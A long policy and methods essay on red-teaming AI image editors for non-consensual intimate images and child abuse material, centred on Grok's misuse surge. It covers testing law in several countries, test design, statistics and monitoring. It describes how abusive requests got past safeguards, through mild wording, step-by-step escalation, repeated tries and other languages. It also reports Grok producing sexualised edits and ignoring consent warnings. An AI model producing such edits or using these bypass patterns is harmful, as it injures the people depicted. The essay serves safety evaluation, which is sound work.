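Home Office minister David Hanson told an opposition peer that companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk, so developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that a repair had worked (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). To check a filter it has changed after an incident, a company needs to repeat the request that got through, which may be a crime if the request was for CSAM.

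Developers can still test the parts of a safeguard separately. OpenAI's classifier, for example, recognised 97% of realistic pictures of children. But a rule against sexualised pictures of children works only if the software recognises both that the person is a child and that the picture is sexual. If a second classifier missed 5% of sexual pictures, the combined rule would miss between 5% and 8%, depending on how often both classifiers missed the same pictures. This range assumes both are as accurate on new abusive edits as on their test pictures, which the developer can't check without making the edits.

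### The UK's unfinished remedy

The UK government announced a remedy on 12 November 2025, about six weeks before the surge on X. Ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and child protection charities to test models, according to the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). A group of experts would help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

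The measure is now in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Both sections came into force on 29 June 2026 and allow the Secretary of State to write regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Parliament must approve the regulations, as Hanson confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a transcript of a House of Lords debate. The Secretary of State must then authorise each tester, and British testers have no new protection until that happens.

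The government at first planned a defence only for CSAM tests but widened it to cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults. The Act allows tests of whether a technology "may be used to create" illegal material, so the defence could cover tests of general-purpose editors as well as tools built for abuse. Ministers can attach conditions, make it a crime to break them, and charge fees.

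The Act permits these tests but doesn't require them. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC argued that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. A voluntary defence helps only developers who want to know how their product fails. But if every small developer had to run these tests, many companies would hold illegal pictures they were poorly equipped to protect. Requiring developers to submit their models to a few authorised bodies would avoid both problems, provided those bodies could keep up with new releases.

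Testers of downloadable models also need to find out how easily someone could retrain a model for abuse. The provision on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* makes it an offence to make, adapt or possess a tool designed for creating CSAM, although the official text still marked the provision as not in force in July 2026. The testing defence can cover that offence, but the Act's list of offences eligible for the defence omits a similar new offence of making or adapting a generator of intimate images of adults. A specialist who retrained a model to see whether it would generate such images might therefore have to rely on other defences, unless ministers add the offence to the list.

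### Testers in the United States

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies the law on AI-made CSAM, describes a similar problem in the United States. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, she said red-teamers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs", while the people they are trying to stop face no such restraint. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing CSAM, but these exemptions don't protect testers from stricter federal law.

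Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. She repeated the call in an opinion article after the Grok surge. As Newser summarises it, she compared AI testers to security researchers, whom the US Justice Department protected only in 2022, after major Russian hacks. The comparison is fair in that both groups have to imitate attackers, but a security researcher can often prove a weakness with a harmless file, while a successful CSAM test produces an illegal picture. A safe harbour for AI testers would therefore need much stricter rules on who may keep the results and for how long.

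Other proposals would leave gaps. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks the states for a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor", which would face the same limit as the Arkansas exemption unless federal law changed too. John Cornyn's Senate bill, introduced in July 2025, would give conditional civil immunity to companies that screen their training data for CSAM, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025). The bill wouldn't protect someone who tests a finished editor.

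The legal risk can explain only a small part of what went wrong with Grok. xAI's staff needed no safe harbour to test for the most common form of abuse, because they could have uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok to put them in bikinis. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blogger's response to Pfefferkorn, supports changing the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer.

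### Sexual test images of real adults

For adults, the legality of a test depends largely on consent. In the UK, sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-made one, was already an offence. Creating or requesting such an image without consent became unlawful on 6 February 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act outlaws non-consensual deepfake pornography of adults and minors (Stanford CIS, 2025). Its criminal provisions concern publication, so a private test carries less risk under that law.

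A tester who makes a nude picture of a stranger creates NCII, whatever the reason. Colleagues may see the picture, somebody could leak it, and the stranger has no chance to object. The UK's testing defence could eventually let authorised testers make such pictures legally, but they should rarely need to, since adults can volunteer. Testers should also ask for the person's permission before making a bikini edit, even where the result isn't legally an intimate image.

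Volunteers need to know what sort of pictures the tester will try to make, who will see them and when the tester will delete them. A company's employees are a convenient but poor choice, because they may feel unable to refuse a manager. Paid volunteers from outside the company would be freer to refuse or withdraw.

### What the substitutes miss

The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from an industry group, advises testers to imitate real offenders as closely as the law allows. Testers have four main ways to do this without making illegal pictures or exposing people who haven't agreed.

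| Substitute | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting adults | The whole system, including whether the person is still recognisable | Children, and adults unlike the volunteers |
| Synthetic faces | Many apparent ages and appearances, without exposing a real person | Filters that treat AI-made pictures differently |
| Stopping at the refusal decision | Prompt filters, input image filters and trained refusals | The image model and the output filter |
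| Proxy tasks | Harmless edits that resemble the abusive one | Whether the editor treats the abusive edit in the same way |

Testing with photographs of consenting adults is the most realistic method, because the editor works on a real photograph and the tester can judge the result. But volunteers are unlikely to be typical of the people abusers target. If most are young models with professional portraits, the results may not apply to a blurred holiday snapshot of a 60-year-old woman. Tests on volunteers who aren't famous also can't show whether a filter for celebrities works.

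A tester can produce thousands of synthetic faces and vary one feature at a time, for example to test whether an editor refuses less often for one skin tone than another. But the pictures may carry an invisible watermark, and an editor that takes watermarked pictures to show invented people could allow edits it would refuse for a real photograph. Synthetic faces also don't solve the legal problem of testing with images of children, because UK law covers AI-made CSAM too.

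A developer can test only the refusal decision by disconnecting the image model and recording whether the other safeguards would have let the request through. This test produces no pictures, but its result can be misleading. In OpenAI's April test, the prompt checks alone missed 156 of 685 forbidden pictures, while the prompt and image checks together missed 27. Testing only the prompt checks would have shown almost six times as many misses as the full system had. A developer also can't use this method to test what happens when a user asks for one change, looks at the result and then asks for a little more.

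Outsiders usually can't disconnect a company's image model, so only the developer can run this test safely. If an outside tester asks a live editor for CSAM and it refuses, no illegal picture exists, but the request could still raise the question of whether the tester attempted a crime. In its blueprint, OpenAI also asks the states to clarify liability for attempts. Doing so without protecting testers could make this work riskier.

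The value of a proxy task depends on the rule the developer is testing. In 2025 OpenAI blocked all edits to uploaded photographs of realistic children. A tester can check that rule directly by asking for a blue coat, because any successful edit breaks the rule. Similarly, a tester can check a rule against edits that leave a person wearing less by asking to replace a winter coat with a T-shirt. But asking for a blue coat would not test a rule that blocks only sexualised edits. Broad rules block more harmless requests, but developers can test them thoroughly without breaking the law, which is a good reason to prefer them for children.

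Removing abuse images from training data is not an adequate substitute for testing a model. Tech Policy Press reports that a model trained without those images may still produce CSAM. If the model has learned what children look like and what adult nudity looks like, it may be able to combine the two.

### Assessing a change before release

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content or use the service to commit certain crimes. Section 9 requires a further assessment before a company significantly changes its service's design or operation. The Act doesn't explicitly require a company to red-team an image editor.

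The duty to assess these risks took effect on 16 March 2025, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which concerns X's UK provider. @Grok gained image editing about a month later, followed by Grok Imagine in July and the "Edit Image" button in December. Ofcom has not yet decided whether any of these was a significant change. There is a strong case that @Grok's image editing was, since it let anyone on X alter a stranger's photograph and publish the result in the same thread.

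The privacy assessments that the Privacy Commissioner of Canada examined don't show whether X Corp. met this duty, because X may have done the assessment that British law requires separately for Ofcom. That assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", so Ofcom could decide that a written forecast is not enough for an image editor if the company never checked what the editor would do.

The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess systemic risks before they introduce a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Like the British law, it doesn't specify which test photographs to use or set a maximum failure rate. The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026.

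### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and CSAM. Ofcom had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts without a verified age could still reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation. X corrected the fault, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making a finding.

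The case was still open in October, and Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

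xAI is not part of this case. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. A picture that @Grok posts on X falls into the first group because other users can see it. A picture that Standalone Grok makes for one person generally doesn't, unless it is pornographic, and then the main duty is to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Standalone Grok. It was still considering whether to investigate the service's age checks.

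This boundary makes little sense for the woman in the photograph, because someone could make the same edit through either route and send it to her colleagues. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, has a wider investigation that covers both X and xAI. It includes how they developed Grok and whether they had appropriate safeguards, so the regulator could examine tests that Ofcom's case doesn't cover.

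In the Lords debate, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Doocey pointed to another gap. She cited the view of Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, that chatbots don't trigger duties about illegal content because the law doesn't regard them as having intent. The same material would be illegal if a person had produced it. The 2026 Act also gives ministers a power to regulate illegal AI-generated content, which they could use to narrow this gap. *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, by the law firm Wiggin, discusses this power.

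Most of Britain's newer rules apply after somebody has made a picture. Since 29 June, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report from the person in it. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of such images. Further rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They would require large platforms to look for previously unseen CSAM, but only in content that users share publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*), so the search would not cover private edits.

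### A crime of supplying the tool

One of the Act's new offences gives developers a direct reason to test. Since 29 June 2026, making or supplying a tool "for use as a generator of purported intimate images" has been punishable by up to three years in prison. A purported intimate image is one that appears to be a photograph or film of a person in an intimate state. The offence also covers online services, and senior managers who consent to or connive at it can be personally guilty.

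The offence applies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would regard the tool as being for that purpose. An app advertised as a way to undress women clearly qualifies. A general-purpose editor probably doesn't qualify merely because some people misuse it. Its developer would be in a weaker position if they learned that the editor often undressed people and kept offering it unchanged.

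A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. Test results could become important evidence. A company could show that it tried thousands of revealing edits on photographs of volunteers, fixed the failures and tested the editor again. Without such records, it would have to persuade the court that it had been reasonable not to check. The offence didn't exist in January, so it can't apply to images that Grok made then.

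### Canada's audits

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada went further than other regulators in specifying what the companies should prove. In June 2026 the Commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law in two ways. They had used people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and a reasonable person would not consider that use appropriate. A fabricated picture still counts as personal information because it appears to be about an identifiable person.

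| Recommendation | The companies' response |
|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine until they can show that its safeguards are sufficient | Refused as unwarranted |
| Develop a formal process for anticipating privacy problems within six months | Accepted, though they said they already had one |
| Pay for an annual independent audit of all three access routes, with statistics on effectiveness | Accepted |
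| Document regular, proactive monitoring within six months | Accepted |
| Report within three months on user warnings and wider pre-release evaluations | Accepted |

The companies also agreed to send quarterly reports with statistics and supporting evidence. Their refusal to suspend the editor matters most in the short term, because people keep using it while the companies collect evidence that the safeguards work. The Commissioner had recommended suspending the editor until the companies demonstrated this.

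The Commissioner can't order a suspension under this law and would need to go to the Federal Court to enforce one. A complete suspension would also have stopped harmless edits, and the companies had already added several safeguards by June. But they had not shown that these worked. They told the Commissioner only that the measures "will improve" detection and are meant to get better over time. A reasonable compromise would have been to suspend edits of people until an independent test was complete and leave the rest of the editor running.

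The audits could be more useful than anything the companies have published, since they would cover @Grok, Grok on X and Standalone Grok separately. Auditors can measure how often the safeguards fail by sending a fixed set of requests to each of the three, but if they count only the violations that X's own staff found, their results will have the same weakness as X's claim that violations had halved. The companies have promised the results to the Commissioner but have not promised to publish them.

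### Who answers for misuse

X Corp. and xAI argued that users bear primary responsibility because users choose the photograph, write the instruction and decide what happens to the pictured person's information. They also argued that people use the tools for personal and artistic purposes, so the companies did not need consent from the people pictured.

The Commissioner pointed out that the companies built and run the tool, and also cited their privacy policies. xAI's policy describes how the company collects the prompts, files and images that users supply, and X's covers posts and users' interactions with them. xAI's computers carry out the edits that users request.

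Companies that host image editors have a much weaker argument against liability for misuse than makers of ordinary tools do, because they receive every request, can refuse it and can examine the picture before delivering it. A camera company can't see what its customers photograph, so it can fairly argue that it shouldn't be liable for every misuse. So can a developer who published an image model for download and can no longer control it, though the developer should still have tested the model first.

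Users and companies can both be responsible for an abusive edit. If the South Carolina man whom xAI sued in July did use Grok to make CSAM, he should answer for it, and the case may deter others. But suppose 10,000 people each ask for one abusive edit and an AI tool produces 80% of them. Suing those users afterwards would prevent none of these pictures, while cutting the rate to 8% would prevent 7,200.

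American criminal law has mostly focused on users. Stanford CIS notes that state laws on AI-made CSAM generally apply to the person who creates or shares a picture, not to the company that provides the tool, although some newer laws and bills target "nudifier" services. Prosecutors who want to change how an AI image editor works therefore need other legal grounds.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia claims, among other things, that X's January announcement about revealing edits was misleading. To win that claim, Virginia wouldn't have to prove that xAI, rather than the user, made any particular picture. It could compare the announcement with what Grok still did afterwards. Reuters obtained sexualised pictures from Grok in 29 of 43 attempts later in January.

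The company says it acted promptly and keeps adjusting its protections. That answers the charge that it did nothing, but it doesn't show that the January announcement was accurate. To show that, the company would need records of how often Grok refused such edits at the time.

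## How to test an editor for abuse of real people

To measure how often its editor refuses abusive edits, a company should build each test from a photograph, an instruction, the earlier turns of the conversation and the access route, because changing any of these can make a harmless request abusive. For example, an instruction to dress someone in the outfit from a second picture becomes abusive if the outfit is lingerie rather than a raincoat. A request for a slightly shorter hem may be harmless the first time but abusive the fifth time in a row. xAI's published tests each consisted only of a written request.

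### What to vary

The failures at Grok and elsewhere suggest what a set of tests should include.

| What varies | Versions to include | Failure that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of person | Private people and public figures, women and men, different skin tones and religious dress | Lists of famous names don't protect private people |
| Apparent age | Adults of all ages, with children only in harmless edits | @Grok sexualised pictures of girls |
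| Wording | Harmless, mild, openly sexual, and with a stated lack of consent | Plain words for clothes worked in December, and Grok ignored warnings about consent in January |
| Language | Equivalent requests in several languages | xAI's supposedly multilingual results covered only English |
| Earlier turns | Single requests and series of small changes | Users asked @Grok for more when the first result was mild |
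| Repeated tries | The same request in up to five new conversations | Grok refused some requests only some of the time |
| Access route | Public reply, private chat, app and programming interface | xAI repaired @Grok before the app |
| Account | New and old, free and paying, adult setting on and off | Charging for access left the same filters in place |

Private people should make up a large share of the test sample. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on the message board 4chan, found that people who weren't celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a research agenda largely from the UK's AI Security Institute, cite this as a shift towards people the abusers know. On X, Fontana and colleagues found that the targets included content creators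 (25.1%), celebrities (23.9%) and private individuals (22.7%). Those shares are rough, because the AI model that assigned the roles was right in only 52% of the cases people checked. About 19% of the targets presented as masculine, so a test using only photographs of women would miss a sizeable minority.

Testers have to be careful about apparent age. Mai and colleagues separate NCII from CSAM by how old the person in the picture looks, so a sexualised edit of an adult volunteer who looks 16 could count as CSAM. Testers should make revealing edits only of people who are unmistakably adults. For anyone who looks younger, they can use harmless edits, within the legal limits on such tests.

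Native speakers should write the requests in each language, since a literal translation may miss the words people use for clothes. Testing in several languages matters because abusers target people around the world. The public figures most often targeted in Fontana and colleagues' data included Indian actors, a Turkish media figure and a Korean pop artist.

Testers need a separate result for each way of accessing the editor. Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app still undressed real people after X had restricted the feature in January. Testing only the @Grok account on X would have missed this. A company can test a public account without publishing the volunteers' pictures by running a closed copy with the same filters and settings.

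A useful test can be inexpensive, though testing every combination would be impractical. Suppose 200 volunteers each supply one ordinary photograph, and testers pair each photograph with ten abusive and five harmless instructions. That gives 3,000 pairs, or 9,000 edits if testers try each pair through three access routes. At four cents per picture, the most Yang and colleagues paid in their benchmark, the edits would cost $360. Running each edit five times would cost $1,800. Reviewing the pictures from a single run at 30 seconds each would take one person 75 hours. Recruiting and protecting the volunteers would probably cost more than the computing.

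### What to measure

An allow rate isn't enough, because some of the returned pictures are harmless. In the Reuters test, Grok sometimes returned a picture of somebody else. Testers should therefore also record whether the person looks more sexualised than in the original and whether others can still recognise them. A hypothetical test of 1,000 abusive requests might produce these results:

| Result | Requests | Share |
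|---|---|---|
| The editor returned a picture | 300 | 30% |
| The person looked more sexualised than in the original | 180 | 18% |
| The person was also still recognisable | 150 | 15% |

Publishing only the first figure would make the editor look twice as dangerous as it was, while publishing only the last would hide how often the safeguards accepted an abusive request that the image model then failed to carry out. Those failures may disappear when the developer improves the model, as they did when Grok Imagine replaced Aurora.

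Reviewers can judge sexualisation by comparing the original and edited pictures without seeing the instruction, which might influence them. They will not always agree, so a company should publish the level of agreement along with the result. When three researchers in Fontana and colleagues' study judged whether Grok had complied in 200 conversations, their agreement scored 0.736, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. They disagreed partly about what counted as intimate.

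Likeness is hard to measure. The law on NCII requires an identifiable person, but Mai and colleagues point out that existing guidance doesn't specify how similar to the person a picture must be. They also cite research in which people's judgments of identity differed from software's similarity scores. One practical method would be a line-up, in which reviewers see only the face from the edited picture and try to pick the volunteer out of six photographs. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. Showing only the face also spares the volunteer from having more people see the whole picture. Reviewers would need a separate check for tattoos and scars, which can identify someone whose face has changed.

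When an editor posts from a public account, the context can identify a person even if the likeness is poor. @Grok posts its edit in the same thread as the original photograph, so readers know whom it is meant to show. Testers should count a sexualised edit posted this way as a failure even if the face is no longer recognisable.

To measure over-refusal, testers need harmless requests that resemble abusive ones. Changing the colour of a swimsuit or replacing a winter coat with a T-shirt is a much better test than brightening a landscape. Testers should send the same requests with photographs of men and women, because a filter tuned mainly on abuse of women may block ordinary edits of women too often.

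The last measure is time to detection. Testers can measure how long after the first abusive request the company restricts the account, removes the picture or limits the feature. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 170 repeat requesters made up a fifth of the 839 users who obtained sexualised edits but accounted for 56.2% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20.3%, or about 34 cases each in five weeks. A system that detected repeat requests could have stopped much of this abuse. But the other 669 users appeared only once, so closing accounts would have done little to stop their requests.

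### UniSAFE's attempt

The closest existing benchmark for comparing editing with generation is *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, March 2026), which tests models that handle both text and pictures. It contains 6,802 cases across seven tasks, four of which produce a picture. For each harmful target picture, the researchers wrote one request to generate it from text and others to reach the same result by editing. In an editing case, the starting picture and the instruction each look harmless alone.

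Three AI models judged each edit, using the original picture, the edited picture and the instruction. Each model compared the two pictures to find what had changed, but then decided only whether the edited picture contained prohibited content. It also rated the severity of any harm. The researchers averaged the three verdicts to calculate the share of cases that ended in a harmful picture.

| Model | Generation from text | Editing one picture | Combining two pictures | Editing over four turns |
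|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | Not tested | 53.9% |

Editing was somewhat riskier than generation for the OpenAI and Google models, and considerably safer for Alibaba's Qwen-Image. The comparison is less direct because the wording changed along with the task. The text requests described the harmful picture, while the editing instructions avoided openly harmful words. OpenAI's and Google's filters may have missed more edits because of the milder wording rather than the presence of a picture.

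A low figure can also mean that a model couldn't carry out the edit. Lee and colleagues suspect this explains why openly available models did relatively well on the more complex tasks. A test should therefore include harmless edits of similar difficulty, because an editor's failure to put someone in a bikini is not evidence of good safeguards if it can't put them in a raincoat either.

UniSAFE has no category for non-consensual intimate imagery. Its sexual categories cover explicit nudity, sexual acts and sexual violence, and its rule on a person's likeness concerns advertising and endorsements. The judges would probably have passed an edit that put a colleague in a bikini, because they assessed the finished picture and not how much the edit had changed the original. The published percentages are averages across seven kinds of harm, from violence to forged documents, so they can't be used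 as rates of sexual abuse.

The starting pictures were AI-generated too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced them, and the researchers dropped any case where it refused, which may have removed some of the cases most likely to trigger a filter. The four-turn test began with a written description, so it included no uploaded photograph. These choices protected real people, but the tests don't show how the editors would treat a real photograph.

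Several newer studies supply parts that UniSAFE lacks. Yang and colleagues' November benchmark uses ordinary, undisguised instructions, though it doesn't score the finished pictures. *VETO* (2026), which tests ways of protecting photographs from AI editors, also used invented people, but its reviewers discarded a pair of picture and instruction if the edit depended on identity and the person wasn't recognisable enough. They also discarded every pair they disagreed about, whereas UniSAFE had a third reviewer settle disagreements. *BODYBENCH* (2026) tests similar protections against sexual edits. Software that undresses people often redraws the body while keeping the face and surroundings, and the study found that a protection that succeeds on the usual editing tests may not work against this. The same caution applies to an editor's safeguards, so a test must include the actual kind of abuse.

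### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose an editor refuses all of 300 abusive requests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still give a perfect score 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

An editor that lets through one abusive request in a hundred could still pass 300 tests without a failure. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Testers would need about 3,000 clean results to lower that limit to 0.1%. If they split 300 tests evenly over three access routes, the limit for each route would be about 3%.

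Tests that share a photograph aren't fully independent, because an editor that misjudges one picture may misjudge it repeatedly. In the design with 200 volunteers, each access route gets 2,000 abusive requests, ten for each photograph. If the results for the same photograph have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of tests is

2,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 1,050

A test with no failures would then rule out failure rates above roughly 0.3%. Adding volunteers would improve the test more than adding instructions for the same photographs.

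A failure rate of 1% sounds low, but it can produce many abusive pictures on a large service. During the surge Grok posted about 490,000 images a day, by the count of The New York Times (2026). Assume that a service receives that many requests and that one in ten is abusive. The one in ten is an assumption, not a measurement. If the safeguards miss 1% of the abusive requests, the daily number of abusive pictures is

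490,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 490

If 41% of requests were abusive, which is the newspaper's minimum figure for the share of sexualised images of women, the same miss rate would produce about 2,000 abusive pictures a day. If 3% were abusive, which is close to the share Fontana and colleagues found in February and March, it would produce about 150.

Repeated tries raise the risk further. If an editor blocks an abusive request 90% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is

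1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

But testers can't tell from the average block rate whether tries are independent. An editor might always allow 10% of abusive requests and always block the rest. Its block rate would be the same, but five tries would still succeed for only 10% of requests. Testers have to repeat each request to find out which kind of editor they have. They should report both the share of requests that succeed on the first try and the share that succeed within five.

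### What tests before release can't predict

A test can measure how often an abusive request succeeds, but not how many people will make one. On a public account, the two are linked because people copy what they see. If each abusive picture inspires k more requests on average, and a share p of those succeed, each picture leads to an average of k × p more.

If k is 3 and the editor accepts 80% of requests, each picture leads to 2.4 more and the trend grows. If the editor accepts 20%, each leads to 0.6 more and the trend dies out. Imperfect safeguards can therefore stop a trend, as long as the acceptance rate p stays below 1/k. But nobody knows k before release, because it depends on who sees the pictures, whether they find them funny and whether someone with a huge audience joins in. When Musk shared bikini pictures on 31 December, he probably raised k without any change to the model or its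 filters.

A limited release can help to estimate k, but the estimate depends on who gets the editor first. If a company opens a public editor to a random 1% of users, almost everyone who sees an abusive picture will be unable to make one like it, so k will look about a hundred times too small. Opening the editor to a whole community, such as the users in one small country, would give a more realistic estimate because the people who see the pictures could also make them. It would also concentrate any harm on that community, so the company should run such a trial only after the editor has passed its earlier tests and while staff are ready to stop it.

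### Monitoring after release

Testing has to continue after the editor's public release. Every day, the company should have people check a sample of edits from each access route. It should also count refused requests, because a drop in abusive pictures could mean that the filters improved or that fewer people tried to make them.

A random sample would find little if abuse were rare. If 490 of 490,000 pictures in a day were abusive, a sample of 2,000 would contain two on average, and about one time in seven it would contain none. The company can find more by using a sensitive classifier to select suspicious edits for review, then adding a random sample of the rest to estimate what the classifier missed. It should sample every day because the rate of abuse varies. In Fontana and colleagues' data, confirmed cases usually made up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations, but the share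 exceeded 4% on several days and once passed 6%.

Outsiders can also sample a public account's conversations. Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to collect about 60,000 conversations a day with @Grok, most of which contained no image. X had declined their request for official research access in late 2025, and they acknowledge that their method probably broke the platform's rules. Independent monitoring shouldn't depend on researchers taking that risk. A regulator or auditor could require the company to provide the same data.

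Private edits are harder to test because only the company can sample them, and its reviewers would see pictures that users expected to remain private. The company could reduce the intrusion by limiting human review to edits that software has flagged as more revealing than the original, but it would then know less about what the software missed. Reviewing a small random sample with faces and backgrounds blurred could fill some of that gap, though reviewers could not check likeness in blurred pictures.

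Reports from victims can reveal harm that software and reviewers missed, such as an edit that removes religious dress. The company should therefore test the reporting system too. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier study of X in which none of the pictures reported as non-consensual nudity came down within three weeks, while copyright complaints brought quick removals. With volunteers' permission, staff could secretly mark harmless stand-in pictures as abusive, and testers could report them and time the response. After a report, the company should also search for other edits of the same photograph so that the victim doesn't have to find and report each one.

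Victims can report only what they find, so a low number of reports doesn't show that a private editor is safe.

Monitoring prevents further harm only if someone acts on what it finds. Before release, the company should set the conditions for opening a feature and for switching it off. One rule might pause all edits that leave people wearing less if confirmed abuse exceeds one in 1,000 edits of people. If the number of edits triples within two days, another rule might pause the same kind of edits until staff find out why. Someone with authority to enforce these rules must be on duty at all times, including holidays such as New Year's Eve.

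The second rule would probably have worked in December. @Grok posted roughly 16,000 images a day up to 28 December, then roughly 100,000 on each of the next two days. A pause by 30 December would have come more than a week before X's first restrictions, and before Grok posted about 4.4 million of the surge's 4.6 million images. It is easy to choose a successful rule in hindsight, and a harmless craze would have triggered this one too. But in a false alarm, users would lose only one kind of edit for a few hours, which is a minor inconvenience on a public account.

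### When the judge is wrong

Companies will use AI judges to sort large numbers of pictures, and their errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an editor fails in 1% of 3,000 abusive tests, or 30 cases. A judge that recognises 95% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of successes would report

0.95 × 30 + 0.02 × 2,970 ≈ 88 failures

That is almost three times the true number. Having people check all 88 would remove most of the false alarms. They should also check a random sample of the cases the judge passed, because the judge will miss some failures.

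Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.962 between their AI judges and human reviewers, but they calculated it from 20 averages, each for one model on one task. The judges could rank models correctly and still misjudge many individual edits. They also differed considerably in how strict they were. For OmniGen2, an openly available editor, the three judges put the share of harmful edits at 32.9%, 42.7% and 59.1%. A developer that chose its judge after seeing these results could nearly halve its reported failure rate.

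The tested model shouldn't judge its own output either. When Lee and colleagues had models do this, many leading models' verdicts matched those of the outside judges only about 60% of the time.

### Protecting the people in the test

A realistic test may create the kind of pictures it is meant to prevent, and Mai and colleagues stress that generating a new abusive image further harms the person shown. Direct tests are still informative. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of 155 face-swap services complied with requests to put faces on nude pictures. Testers can reduce the harm by using pictures of consenting adults, deleting the results on an agreed date and stopping early when an editor does badly.

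Stopping early greatly reduces the number of abusive pictures that testing produces. If an editor makes five abusive pictures in its first ten tests, its true failure rate on similar requests is probably between 19% and 81%. Even 19% is far too high, so testers have no reason to make another thousand pictures. Only an editor that keeps refusing needs thousands of tests, and it will produce few abusive pictures during them.

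Reviewers also need protection from disturbing material. Fontana and colleagues had only one person check all 2,643 flagged conversations so that fewer people would see it, but this meant every confirmed case depended on that person's judgment. As a compromise, a second person could check a small random sample, with the pictures blurred wherever the decision doesn't require full detail.

### Keeping the test useful

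If testers publish every photograph and instruction, developers can train their editors to refuse those particular requests, and abusers can learn which requests work. An independent auditor could publish the method, the types of request and the results, but keep the photographs and exact wording secret. Replacing a third of the cases in each round would help show whether developers had trained their editors on the test. If an editor blocks 99% of the old cases but only 80% of comparable new ones, its developer has probably trained it on the old cases without making it much safer.

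Outsiders must then trust the auditor, so a second organisation should be able to inspect the secret cases. The auditor should report serious weaknesses to the developer first. Computer security researchers do this routinely, but Mai and colleagues point out that no body like those in computer security coordinates reports about the misuse of generative AI. Early warning also works badly with services that exist to undress people in photographs, since their operators profit from the weakness. That objection doesn't apply to a general-purpose editor whose developer wants to fix the weakness.

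### What stricter settings cost

Any company that measures only abuse will be tempted to block too much. Of the same 490,000 requests a day, 49,000 are abusive and 441,000 are harmless. If a stricter filter cut missed abuse from 2% to 1% but raised over-refusal from 1% to 3%, it would prevent 490 more abusive pictures a day and block 8,820 more harmless edits, or 18 for each abusive picture prevented.

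This trade-off seems worthwhile for a public account that can edit strangers' photographs. Someone who can't get @Grok to change the colour of a dress can use another editor, but a woman whose colleagues have seen a sexualised picture of her can't undo that. A private tool for fashion businesses that have signed releases from their models could reasonably use a looser setting. The company should publish both error rates for each access route so that people can judge its choices.
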